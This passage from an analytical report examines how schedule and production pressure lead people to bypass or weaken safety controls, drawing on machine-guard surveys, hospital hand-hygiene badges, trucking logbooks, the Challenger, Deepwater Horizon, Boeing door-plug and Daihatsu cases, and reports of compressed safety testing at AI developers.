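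Inspectors and safety specialists rated the hazard from the bypass higher than operators did, at 4.23 on average compared with 2.53, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at the machine. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on the 202 machines, though not all because of the bypass. Apfeld and colleagues suggested that operators who had seen nothing go wrong a thousand times concluded that nothing ever would. This fits the theories of drift, in which a clean record misleads people, better than the idea that operators knowingly take the risk. Inspectors may also overrate hazards, since their job is to look for them.

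The insurers' association repeated the survey online between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports that respondents estimated, on average, that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed guard, 10% permanently and the rest for particular tasks. In wood and metalworking the figure was 29.6%. Since a machine counts as bypassed if any one of its guards is, the share of machines should usually be higher than the share of guards. The new figure is nevertheless lower than the earlier one, which suggests a real improvement since 2006, and 57% of respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the previous decade. But the two surveys used different recruitment methods, and both rely on respondents' guesses.

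Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of a bypass. These respondents estimated that 33% of machines in their firms had bypassed guards, compared with 22.9% among respondents who said supervisors had not known of any. Accidents caused by a bypass were also about twice as common in the first group (36.8% of firms against 17.9%). Tolerant supervisors probably encourage bypassing, but an accident also leads to an investigation, which may be how the respondent learned that a supervisor knew.

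### Badges that record each wash

If staff skip a control when nobody is looking, an obvious remedy is to monitor them constantly. The badges that Dai and colleagues used were sold for this purpose. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), the same four researchers, studied what happened when hospitals introduced the badges, following 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. The units started using the badges at different times, so the team could separate the effect of the badges from general trends such as a public hygiene campaign.

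Tracking had a large effect at first. UCLA Anderson Review reports that staff used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before tracking, and 46 times when it started. Workers without a badge did not change their habits, so it is unlikely that something else in the hospital caused the rise.

Use kept growing until month 20 and then declined. After three years, it had fallen back to its level in the first month of tracking, which was still far above the level before tracking. The team calculated that at this pace the gain would take ten years to disappear completely. Staats and colleagues found the biggest improvements in units that already had strong hand-washing norms, so the badges helped less in the units where managers most needed them.

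After nine units stopped tracking individuals, their dispensers recorded less use than before the badges were introduced. Staats and colleagues suggested that three years of external checking had displaced the staff's own motivation, leaving little when the checking stopped. Staff might also have read the withdrawal of the badges as a sign that managers no longer cared. The units did not stop at random either, and a hospital that gives up on tracking may have had a budget crisis or a change of management that would have harmed hygiene anyway. With only nine units, it is difficult to tell these explanations apart. A manager who plans a temporary monitoring programme should still take the result seriously, because staff may end up less careful than if the programme had never existed.

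Dai and colleagues used badges to measure the decline in hand washing over a shift, so the caregivers washed less often as they got busier even though a device was recording every missed wash. Together, the two studies show that tracking raised overall compliance but did not stop pressure from reducing it.

The researchers also did not measure where the time for extra washing came from. If each of the about 18 additional uses per bed takes 15 seconds, staff on a 25-bed unit spend almost two more hours a day on hand hygiene. They might have taken this time from breaks or conversation, or hurried some other check that the badges did not record.

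### Electronic logbooks for truck drivers

In American trucking, researchers did look at what else changed. To prevent accidents caused by fatigue, federal law limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile, so they lose money whenever they stop. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device, which records when the truck is moving. The government began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018. It had forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

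Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, examined some four million roadside inspections and all officially recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used a few of these carriers as a comparison group for the small firms that had waited until the deadline. They set out their raw figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*:

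| Size of carrier | Deliberate hours violations | Weekly citations for unsafe driving | Weekly crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | From 10.6% to 6.0% of inspections | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Fell | Up 18.6% | Rose by a similar amount |
| Large fleets | Few before or after | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, not significant |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Citations rose most among the drivers whose hours the mandate restricted most. The increase was smaller after allowing for other changes, but it remained. A University of Arkansas summary of the published paper reports that unsafe-driving violations rose 26% for carriers with one truck, while hours violations fell 43%.

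Scott and colleagues explain this with the criminological concept of offence displacement, in which some crime moves to the next street when the police watch one. The drivers' arithmetic makes this explanation plausible. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles a day by driving for 12 hours at 60 miles per hour and logging only 11. With an honest log, the driver covers only 660 miles at that speed, and has to average more than 65 miles per hour to make up the difference. A driver who owns the truck would otherwise lose about $140 a day, before fuel and other costs, at the average rate of $2.34 a mile that FreightWaves quoted about five years after the mandate.

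The device also made the deadline more visible. Balthrop, quoted in *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022), pointed out that a driver who sees 20 minutes left on the dashboard has every incentive to rush. The overdue-medicine alert in the Australian hospital probably had a similar effect. With a paper log, a driver delayed at a loading dock could drive half an hour past the limit and falsify the entry. This broke the rule, but it may occasionally have been safer than racing to a parking space.

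The mandate did help some drivers to resist pressure. FreightWaves' *DOT* describes a report to Congress in which the US Department of Transportation noted that drivers credited the devices with stopping dispatchers from encouraging or forcing them to exceed their hours. Paper logs had let drivers oblige an insistent dispatcher, but now a driver can honestly reply that the extra hours would show up in the electronic log.

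### Disputed evidence on speeding

Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed that drivers started to speed more. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that he had compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after it and found a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

The two analyses differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Bryan looked at the whole industry, while Scott and colleagues found the largest increase among the smallest carriers, so both could be right about the drivers they studied. Bryan also compared different seasons, with an earlier period from August to March and a later one from April to November. The devices had been compulsory for more than three months of his earlier period, so some drivers had already adjusted. Scott and colleagues used a better method, mostly comparing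 the same months of 2017 and 2018.

Bryan's explanation supports the idea of displacement. He thought drivers had slowed down because many carriers bought the logging device as part of a larger system that also reports the truck's speed to the office. Those firms monitored speed as well as hours. An owner who drives alone has no office to report to, and may have bought the cheapest device that satisfied the rule.

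Another weakness of the citations is that they depend on what police officers do. The Department of Transportation said that electronic logs take less time to check, which frees officials for other enforcement. Some of the additional citations might therefore reflect stricter policing of small carriers rather than worse driving. Stricter policing would not explain the crashes, but crash numbers are erratic, and critics said the study should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop considered those too difficult to identify.

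Later evidence has not supported the forecast either. In *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, Elking (2022) separately analysed road deaths and found that the mandate had not reduced them and might have increased them. The Department of Transportation told Congress that it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety because of the pandemic and several rule changes in the meantime. Compliance with the hours rule also slipped a little after first improving. On the official measure, which apparently covers a narrower set of violations, the share of inspections that found a violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018 (FreightWaves, *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*), but had risen to about 0.77% by December 2021.

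The mandate clearly made drivers keep to their hours, but there is no good evidence that it made the roads safer. It probably made small carriers drive more dangerously, though this is less certain.

### Watching more than the rule

The trucking data show why an employer can't conclude that safety has improved just because workers comply more with a monitored rule. Monitoring makes one rule harder to break but doesn't reduce the pressure, so workers look for other ways to save time. They usually find one that nobody records, and it can be more dangerous than the old shortcut. The University of Arkansas summary notes that research has linked fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

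Displacement is most likely when people's income depends on output and they can still choose how to produce it, as is the case for truck drivers. Hospital staff aren't paid per patient, so they may have less reason to make up the time they spend washing their hands, though nobody has checked. Engineers at an AI company that logs their activity might respond like either group, depending on what their managers reward.

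It therefore makes sense to decide, before monitoring begins, where else workers might cut corners and to measure that too. For trucks, the obvious choice is speed. For nurses with hand-washing badges, a hospital could check whether they scan fewer medicines or give more of them late. It should also track the harm that the control is meant to prevent, such as infections or crashes, because workers can follow a monitored rule and take shortcuts elsewhere, but any resulting harm of that kind is still counted. Such harm is rare, so a single hospital may have to wait years for a clear answer and would do better to pool its data with others.

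Monitoring everything would be one way to block displacement, but it has drawbacks. Regulators had proposed requiring speed limiters on heavy vehicles, which would stop drivers from making up lost time on the motorway. According to FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), the US trucking regulator and its sister agency have withdrawn the proposal, on the grounds that trucks became a hazard when they had to travel more slowly than the surrounding traffic. Balthrop had raised a similar concern about other motorists trying to pass. The regulator has also kept an exemption from the logbook rule for trucks from before the 2000 model year, so firms can legally avoid the rule by running trucks that old.

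The alternative to monitoring drivers is to reduce the pressure on them. FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance* reports the sociologist Karen Levy's view that logging devices may be only a "Band-Aid" on the underlying causes of fatigue. Scott and colleagues suggested more flexible hours, because small carriers lose much of their working day waiting for customers to load and unload, whereas large carriers can often leave a trailer and drive off with another. FMCSA has introduced two pilot programmes to study whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. If it also measures how fast they drive, it could find out whether reducing the pressure works better than monitoring for its effects.

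## Investigations of accidents and falsified safety tests

Badges and electronic logbooks record what nurses and drivers do, but not what their managers approve. Investigators who can read memos and question witnesses can trace a bypass to decisions made higher in the organisation. Government inquiries did so after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and after a Boeing 737-9 lost a side panel in flight. The Japanese carmaker Daihatsu appointed an independent committee after admitting that it had rigged safety tests.

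### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was made of stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed every joint, the second as a backup. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Before each flight, Thiokol certified in writing that its boosters were ready, and any serious problem was supposed to be reported up to NASA headquarters through a series of reviews.

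The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor its contractor Morton Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

- In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. The review for the next flight did not consider it.
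- In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials later said that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, which the man who signed the waiver denied.
- In early 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, so managers decided it was safe to keep flying.
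- In April 1985, a ring in a different booster joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring stopped the gas, but lost 0.032 inches itself.

Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded in July 1985 with a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems that someone had to resolve or justify before a launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know that the constraint existed.

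In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the chairman of the Rogers Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that the director of engineering at NASA's Marshall center wanted old problems off the list. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, testified that he had rejected the request but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. As a result, *Challenger* flew with no waiver on record.

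One safety check made O-ring damage more likely. Technicians blew air between the two rings to make sure that they sealed. After NASA raised the air pressure for the joints between segments, more than half of all missions had O-ring damage in those joints, compared with only one damaged joint in the first nine flights. The air was blowing holes in a protective putty, and hot gas then came through the holes. Thiokol and NASA knew this, but they were choosing between two hazards, not bypassing a control. They kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

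The pressure on NASA came from its flight schedule. The Rogers Commission reported that NASA wanted 24 flights a year by 1990, struggled to manage nine in 1985, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. NASA had also promised launch dates to customers. Some contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more, and technicians had taken 45 of the parts they needed for *Challenger* from other shuttles. The readiness review for *Challenger*'s last flight happened while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so reviewers couldn't consider the O-ring damage from that mission. The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch itself.

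### The night before the launch

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, and forecasters expected the next morning to be well below freezing. That evening, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiffer, so it more slowly fills the gap that opens when the booster ignites. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

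The Rogers Commission reconstructed the meeting from testimony. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might not fly until April under it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

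Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe. Lund said he had not noticed the change until several days later: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Almost nobody had data on O-rings at such low temperatures. Normally this would have been a reason to wait, but that night it meant the engineers could not prove the launch was unsafe.

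The managers also misread the data they had. They looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage, which included both warm and cold days, and found no pattern. Across the whole record, the joints between segments had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage included the four coldest. The joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off.

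The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also noted that nobody had invited a safety specialist to the meeting. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections.

### Vaughan's disagreement with the Commission

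Diane Vaughan developed the theory of normalisation of deviance from the Challenger disaster, which she had originally chosen as an example of misconduct. As she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), the Commission had identified rule violations, and she picked the three most controversial for close study. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the managers had followed NASA's rules in all three.

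At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an additional engineering review, and a launch constraint was meant to ensure that this review took place. Commission members had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in documents on the boosters, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in documents on other parts of the shuttle, because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to state whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had themselves produced the earlier assessments that the shuttle was safe to fly.

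She therefore called the accident a mistake, not misconduct. In her account, production pressure determined which problems got attention. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes that let NASA recover the boosters from the sea than on the joints, because losing a booster was expensive. With the joints, "we were just eroding O-rings", which had no serious economic consequences. Information was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. Engineers at the lowest level argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, but the top level got two pages and a ten-minute briefing. The Commission documented a case from February 1985 in which an 18-page analysis that mentioned cold weather was reduced to a one-page chart that omitted it.

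The Commission and Vaughan agree on most of the events, including the gradual acceptance of damage. The Commission placed more emphasis on managers who kept problems to themselves, and concluded that the waivers had compromised safety. If Vaughan is right, disciplining those managers would have achieved little, because their replacements would have followed the same procedures. NASA needed to prevent the person who imposed a constraint from also waiving it.

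Her correction doesn't fully clear Marshall, because the Commission cited a NASA requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall had not reported this one. She also says the Commission misreported a 1977 memo by the engineer Leon Ray, claiming that he called the joint design unacceptable when he had only called leaving it unchanged unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint quotes him correctly and describes a later memo he drafted that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable".

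In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, Allinson mocks the idea that the launch decision was business as usual, made by administrators merely following bureaucratic habit. His criticism is unfair to her account of the earlier years, which has strong documentary evidence. It is more convincing about the last night, when four managers overruled a specific warning from their own engineers and, by Lund's own account, reversed the normal burden of proof.

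### Deepwater Horizon and the misread pressure test

The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. BP had planned to drill the well in 51 days for about $96 million, but by the day of the accident the rig was 43 days late for its next location. A congressional committee, quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International, reported that BP was paying Transocean about $500,000 a day for the rig. At that rate, the delay cost about $21.5 million, or about $21,000 an hour, excluding other contractors' fees.

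The Deepwater Horizon crew was preparing to close the Macondo well temporarily and leave. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), the team had trouble during the cementing but wrongly concluded that the job had succeeded. They then ran a negative pressure test, the main remaining check on the cement.

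For this test, the crew replaces some of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, so that the pressure inside the well falls below that in the surrounding rock. They then release the remaining pressure at the top and wait. The pressure stays at zero if the cement holds, and a rise probably means that oil or gas is leaking in.

During a test at Macondo, the pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, at one point to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second, narrower pipe showed no flow, although the two readings should have agreed. The crew accepted a colleague's theory that heavy mud higher up was distorting the first reading, relied on the second, and declared the test a success. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill rejected that theory. A knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig that day, but the commission found that nobody asked him about the result (Claims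 Journal, 2011). It thought the blowout might never have happened if someone had consulted him or an engineer on shore.

The crew very likely did not know the test had failed, since they would have been among the first to die. They ran the test, but reinterpreted its ambiguous result in a way that left them unprotected. They probably preferred the reassuring explanation, and the schedule gave them no reason to look for another.

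### Whether BP chose money over safety

The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available, and judged that seven of them saved time. They included not waiting for more of the devices that centre the steel casing in the hole, not running a further test of the cement, and not investigating the pressure readings. BP's engineers on shore made most of these decisions, so the rig crew had little margin for error.

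Commission members nevertheless said they did not believe anyone had consciously put profit over safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) questioned how they could know this, given that BP's choices had often saved time and money and, in the panel's words, "introduced additional risk". The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, complained that the media had drawn overarching conclusions. The congressional committee was harsher, writing that BP appeared to have repeatedly chosen risky procedures to cut costs and save time.

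The commission could establish that a decision had saved time and that a safer option existed, but not that saving time was the reason. An engineer may also have had a technical argument for the quicker method. When an hour costs $21,000, people may come to see the quicker of two apparently safe methods as good engineering without ever mentioning money. Investigators therefore shouldn't expect to find a memo that weighs money against lives. The commission also had limited means to search for one, because Congress never gave it the power to compel testimony.

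Comparing BP's other decisions would give better evidence, but an investigation of one well cannot do this. If BP's engineers nearly always chose the quicker method, time probably decided the matter. It probably did not if they chose the slower method about as often when it was safer as when it was riskier.

The usual safety statistics would not have given much warning either. The national commission distinguished between occupational safety (protecting workers from injury) and process safety (controlling the larger hazards of the operation). Injury records like those Caskey and Ozel studied mostly measure occupational safety, so a rig can report very few injuries even while its crew misreads the tests meant to prevent a blowout.

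### The missing record for the Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 16,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. CBS News reports that 177 people were on board, eight suffered minor injuries, and the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing.

*NTSB Faults Boeing Training in 2024 Max 9 Door Failure* (Wilder, 2025) reports that workers had opened the door plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets. Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record, so that others would know to refit the bolts and an inspector would check the work. Nobody created one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, explained in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that only certain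 technicians were supposed to open or close the plugs. None of them was working when someone closed this one, and because there was no removal record, nobody inspected it.

The inspection therefore depended on paperwork from the people whose work it was supposed to check. They disabled two controls by omitting one document, and an auditor who sampled removal records could have found a proper inspection for every one. The auditor could have noticed this gap only by starting from the aircraft and looking for work that had no record.

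WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* adds that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout. Investigators still did not know who had refitted the door plug, so they could not say whether that person knowingly took a shortcut. The person may have closed the plug without a specialist to keep the production line moving, or may not have known that closing it required one.

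The NTSB leaned towards the second explanation. It found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process correctly. It also blamed ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB did not mention deadlines in the probable cause, and extra time alone would not have helped workers who did not understand the procedure, so this accident is weaker evidence about production pressure than the other cases.

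Manufacturing Dive reports that Boeing had also not fully implemented its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Boeing started the system in 2016 as part of a settlement of 13 enforcement cases and changed it after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, but it was still unfinished after more than seven years. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. Only senior management could have completed this system, whereas the missing record was a factory-floor problem.

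### Rigged crash tests at Daihatsu

Before selling a new model, a carmaker must show regulators that it meets safety standards, and the carmaker carries out many of the tests itself. In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted to cheating in side-collision tests. Staff had altered the door lining on the test cars to make it less likely to break into sharp edges. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* reports that 88,000 cars were affected, all built in Thailand and Malaysia.

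Daihatsu then commissioned an inquiry from retired judge Makoto Kaiami, another lawyer and a former transport ministry official, who published their findings in December (The Sun Daily). Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 174 further irregularities in 25 test categories, covering 64 models and three engines. The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014 (Fortune, 2023). Daihatsu stopped selling every model then in production.

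Some staff modified the car for the test, while others changed the result. In certain crash tests, staff set off the airbag with a timer instead of the car's own sensor, and the paperwork looked the same as if they had used the sensor. Such a test can show what the airbag does once it inflates, but not whether the car would inflate it in a real crash.

The committee began its explanation with the development schedule, and Top Gear Philippines quotes its criticism of "management's promotion of short-term development" without adequate supporting measures. Daihatsu staff carried out the falsification, but executives had planned launches so tightly that there was practically no room for a failed test. A failure meant changing the design, testing again and delaying a car that dealers were expecting, so staff felt they had to pass the first time. Kaiami told reporters that pressure for good results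 kept people from reporting problems to their superiors. He also criticised upper management for having so little to do with the workers.

Toyota knew of no accidents connected with the irregularities, and Top Gear Philippines reported that the cars met government standards. If so, Daihatsu might have been able to obtain many of the falsified results honestly with more time. That would make the cheating less dangerous than it sounds, but it also helps explain why it lasted so long, because staff who falsified a test and then saw the car perform safely had good reason to consider the test a formality.

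Of the four cases, Daihatsu's is the closest to an AI developer's evaluations before a release. In both, the company tests a product it wants to sell, usually after setting a launch date, and a bad result is expensive. A weak crash test or a weak evaluation may cause no visible harm for years. But crash tests have fixed legal standards, and a regulator can repeat them on a car from a showroom, so it was probably harder for Daihatsu's staff to persuade themselves that an altered test was legitimate than it would be for an AI developer's staff. There is often no external standard that prohibits an AI developer from leaving out a difficult part of an evaluation.

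### Comparing the forms of bypass

| Case | What happened to the control | Who did it | Evidence that pressure contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Managers waived a launch constraint and raised the limit for acceptable damage | Managers at Marshall and Thiokol | Strong for the flight schedule, disputed for managers' motives |
| Deepwater Horizon | The crew did the pressure test but explained away a bad result | BP and Transocean staff on the rig, after risky decisions on shore | Most of the risky decisions saved time, but nobody proved that this was the reason |
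| Boeing 737-9 | Workers omitted a record, so nobody inspected the plug | Unidentified factory workers | Not part of the NTSB's probable cause |
| Daihatsu | Staff altered test cars and falsified results | Staff responsible for testing, on schedules set by executives | The committee blamed the schedules directly |

NASA's managers signed and filed their waivers, whereas Daihatsu's staff hid what they had done, so at least some of them must have known they were breaking the rules. Vaughan's theory therefore fits NASA much better than Daihatsu, where stronger penalties or surprise retests might have deterred the staff.

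In all four cases, nobody independent of the schedule examined the decisive evidence before work went ahead. NASA's safety staff were not at the meeting, the visiting engineer did not hear about the pressure readings, no inspector saw the door plug, and regulators received Daihatsu's altered results. This is a good reason to give someone outside the project both the raw results and the authority to stop it. But we don't know how often independent reviewers in other organisations approved the work anyway.

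### Hindsight

After an accident, investigators know which part failed and can read everything written about it, but managers had to identify that part beforehand. Vaughan found that more than 700 shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the booster joint, so a document that described the joint's failure as catastrophic did not stand out. The warnings were also inconsistent, because several flights without damage might follow one with damage, and by the time damage had become frequent, people were used to it.

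This does not excuse every missed warning. In October 1985, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". The report's urgency was clear even before the accident. A fair test is whether a warning was specific and alarming when written, and whether it reached someone who could act.

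Witnesses also testify with hindsight. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known what he later heard in testimony. But he also admitted that on the morning of the launch, he had heard that some people at Thiokol initially recommended against flying below 53°F. He did not pass this on because he had seen a signed document saying that the matter was settled. Officials who say they would have stopped an operation if they had known more may believe it, but their answers are poor evidence of what they would have done under pressure.

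### The shortcuts that ended harmlessly

Even a perfect accident report can't show how dangerous a shortcut is in general, because it covers only cases that ended badly. Suppose that investigators find a certain shortcut in 90% of accidents. If $a$ is this share and $s$ is the share of all operations with the same shortcut, the risk with the shortcut, relative to the risk without it, is

$$\frac{a/s}{(1-a)/(1-s)}$$

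Investigators might find that crews took a particular shortcut in nine out of ten accidents. If crews take it in 30% of all operations, an accident is 21 times as likely when they do. If they take it in half of all operations, an accident is nine times as likely, and if they take it in 90%, the shortcut makes no difference. Investigators normally know, at best, how many of the accidents involved the shortcut, but they don't know how often crews take it across all operations.

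At the meeting before the *Challenger* launch, managers mistakenly looked only at flights with damage. If they had included the undamaged flights, most of which took place on warmer days, they would have seen that cold made damage more likely.

Cases that cause no serious harm often remain little known even when someone records them. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* describes an earlier incident in which another crew also declared a negative pressure test successful. The barrier then failed and mud spewed onto the rig floor, but the crew shut the well in time. British authorities kept the report confidential, and Transocean's advisory notes never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew. The incident came to light because it resembled a disaster, and nobody knows how many other crews misread a test on a well where the cement held.

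Daihatsu is a partial exception, because its inquiry began with a whistleblower rather than an accident. The committee found 174 irregularities and no known injuries, and accident reports lack this kind of information. But it examined only one company, which had already admitted cheating. In 2024, Japan's transport ministry told 85 manufacturers to check their own certification work. By June, five of them had reported irregularities, including Toyota and Honda. This figure is likely to be too low, because companies that investigate themselves will probably miss or omit some cases. It is still a better guide to how common the practice is than accident reports are, because the ministry also asked companies that had not had an accident or scandal.

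## Safety procedures under pressure at AI developers

No inquiry comparable to the Rogers Commission has yet examined an AI developer. Outsiders rely on the companies' own documents, a lawsuit, a few former employees who gave their names, and news reports that quote unnamed people. A company's document is good evidence when the company admits a failing and poor evidence when it reassures customers. A state that sues a company still has to prove its allegations. An anonymous employee may well be right, but readers can't tell how much of the process the employee saw.

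### Shorter tests

OpenAI fitted the safety tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff felt pressed to hurry through a new protocol for catastrophic risks because leaders had already set the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

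An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company had not cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the team responsible for these tests said that staff had completed all of them on a compressed timeline, and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI and its critics therefore largely agree that the tests were done in a hurry, but disagree about whether their quality suffered. Nobody outside the company can judge that from the fact that staff completed the tests.

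The launch party is limited evidence, because companies plan launches in advance and can still cancel them. OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice feature to the autumn because safety tests were continuing, so a launch date could move. It would be more informative to know what test result would have made the company postpone the whole model.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI had allowed about six months for GPT-4, and one person who tested it said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The sources on the newer models, including o3, were anonymous, but METR, an outside evaluator, said publicly that it had relatively little time with o3.

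OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is reasonable for some tests. A computer can put 10,000 fixed questions to a model overnight, and nobody is safer if staff spend a month doing it by hand. The number of days is also a crude measure of effort, since ten testers do as much work in one week as two do in five.

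Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Someone has to try the model, notice something odd, and design a new test for it. If testers really needed two months to find some of GPT-4's capabilities, automated tests written afterwards can check for those capabilities in an hour, but they may miss new ones. OpenAI could check its claim by giving a team a few days to test an older model whose dangerous capabilities took months to discover, using only methods that don't rely on the earlier findings.

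OpenAI's Astra model has the best-documented test period of 2026. OpenAI based its first warning about the model, on 7 August, on expert opinion and evaluations from the previous few days. It then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold. If the launch had been due in the first week of August, managers would have had to decide whether to launch based on the early evidence.

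Astra's case doesn't show how long OpenAI tests a model that raises no safety concerns. Astra was also unusually capable, and large dangers are easier to find quickly than borderline ones.

### Approvals and documents that came late

The clearest known case of a skipped approval dates from late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some users had received results from an early version and that the board had approved the trial only afterwards.

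This is stronger evidence than the reports about test periods, because a named witness made the claim and the company later conceded its main point. Nobody has established that a deadline was the reason, although Microsoft was preparing to launch a new version of its Bing search engine at the time. The spokesman may have first denied the claim because he didn't know what engineers had put into a small trial. If so, a safety board that relied on the company to tell it about trials had the same weakness as Boeing's inspectors, who could check the door plug only if somebody recorded opening it.

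Later cases mostly concern documentation. Developers usually publish a model card or system card that describes a model's safety tests and their results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card on 20 August, six weeks later.

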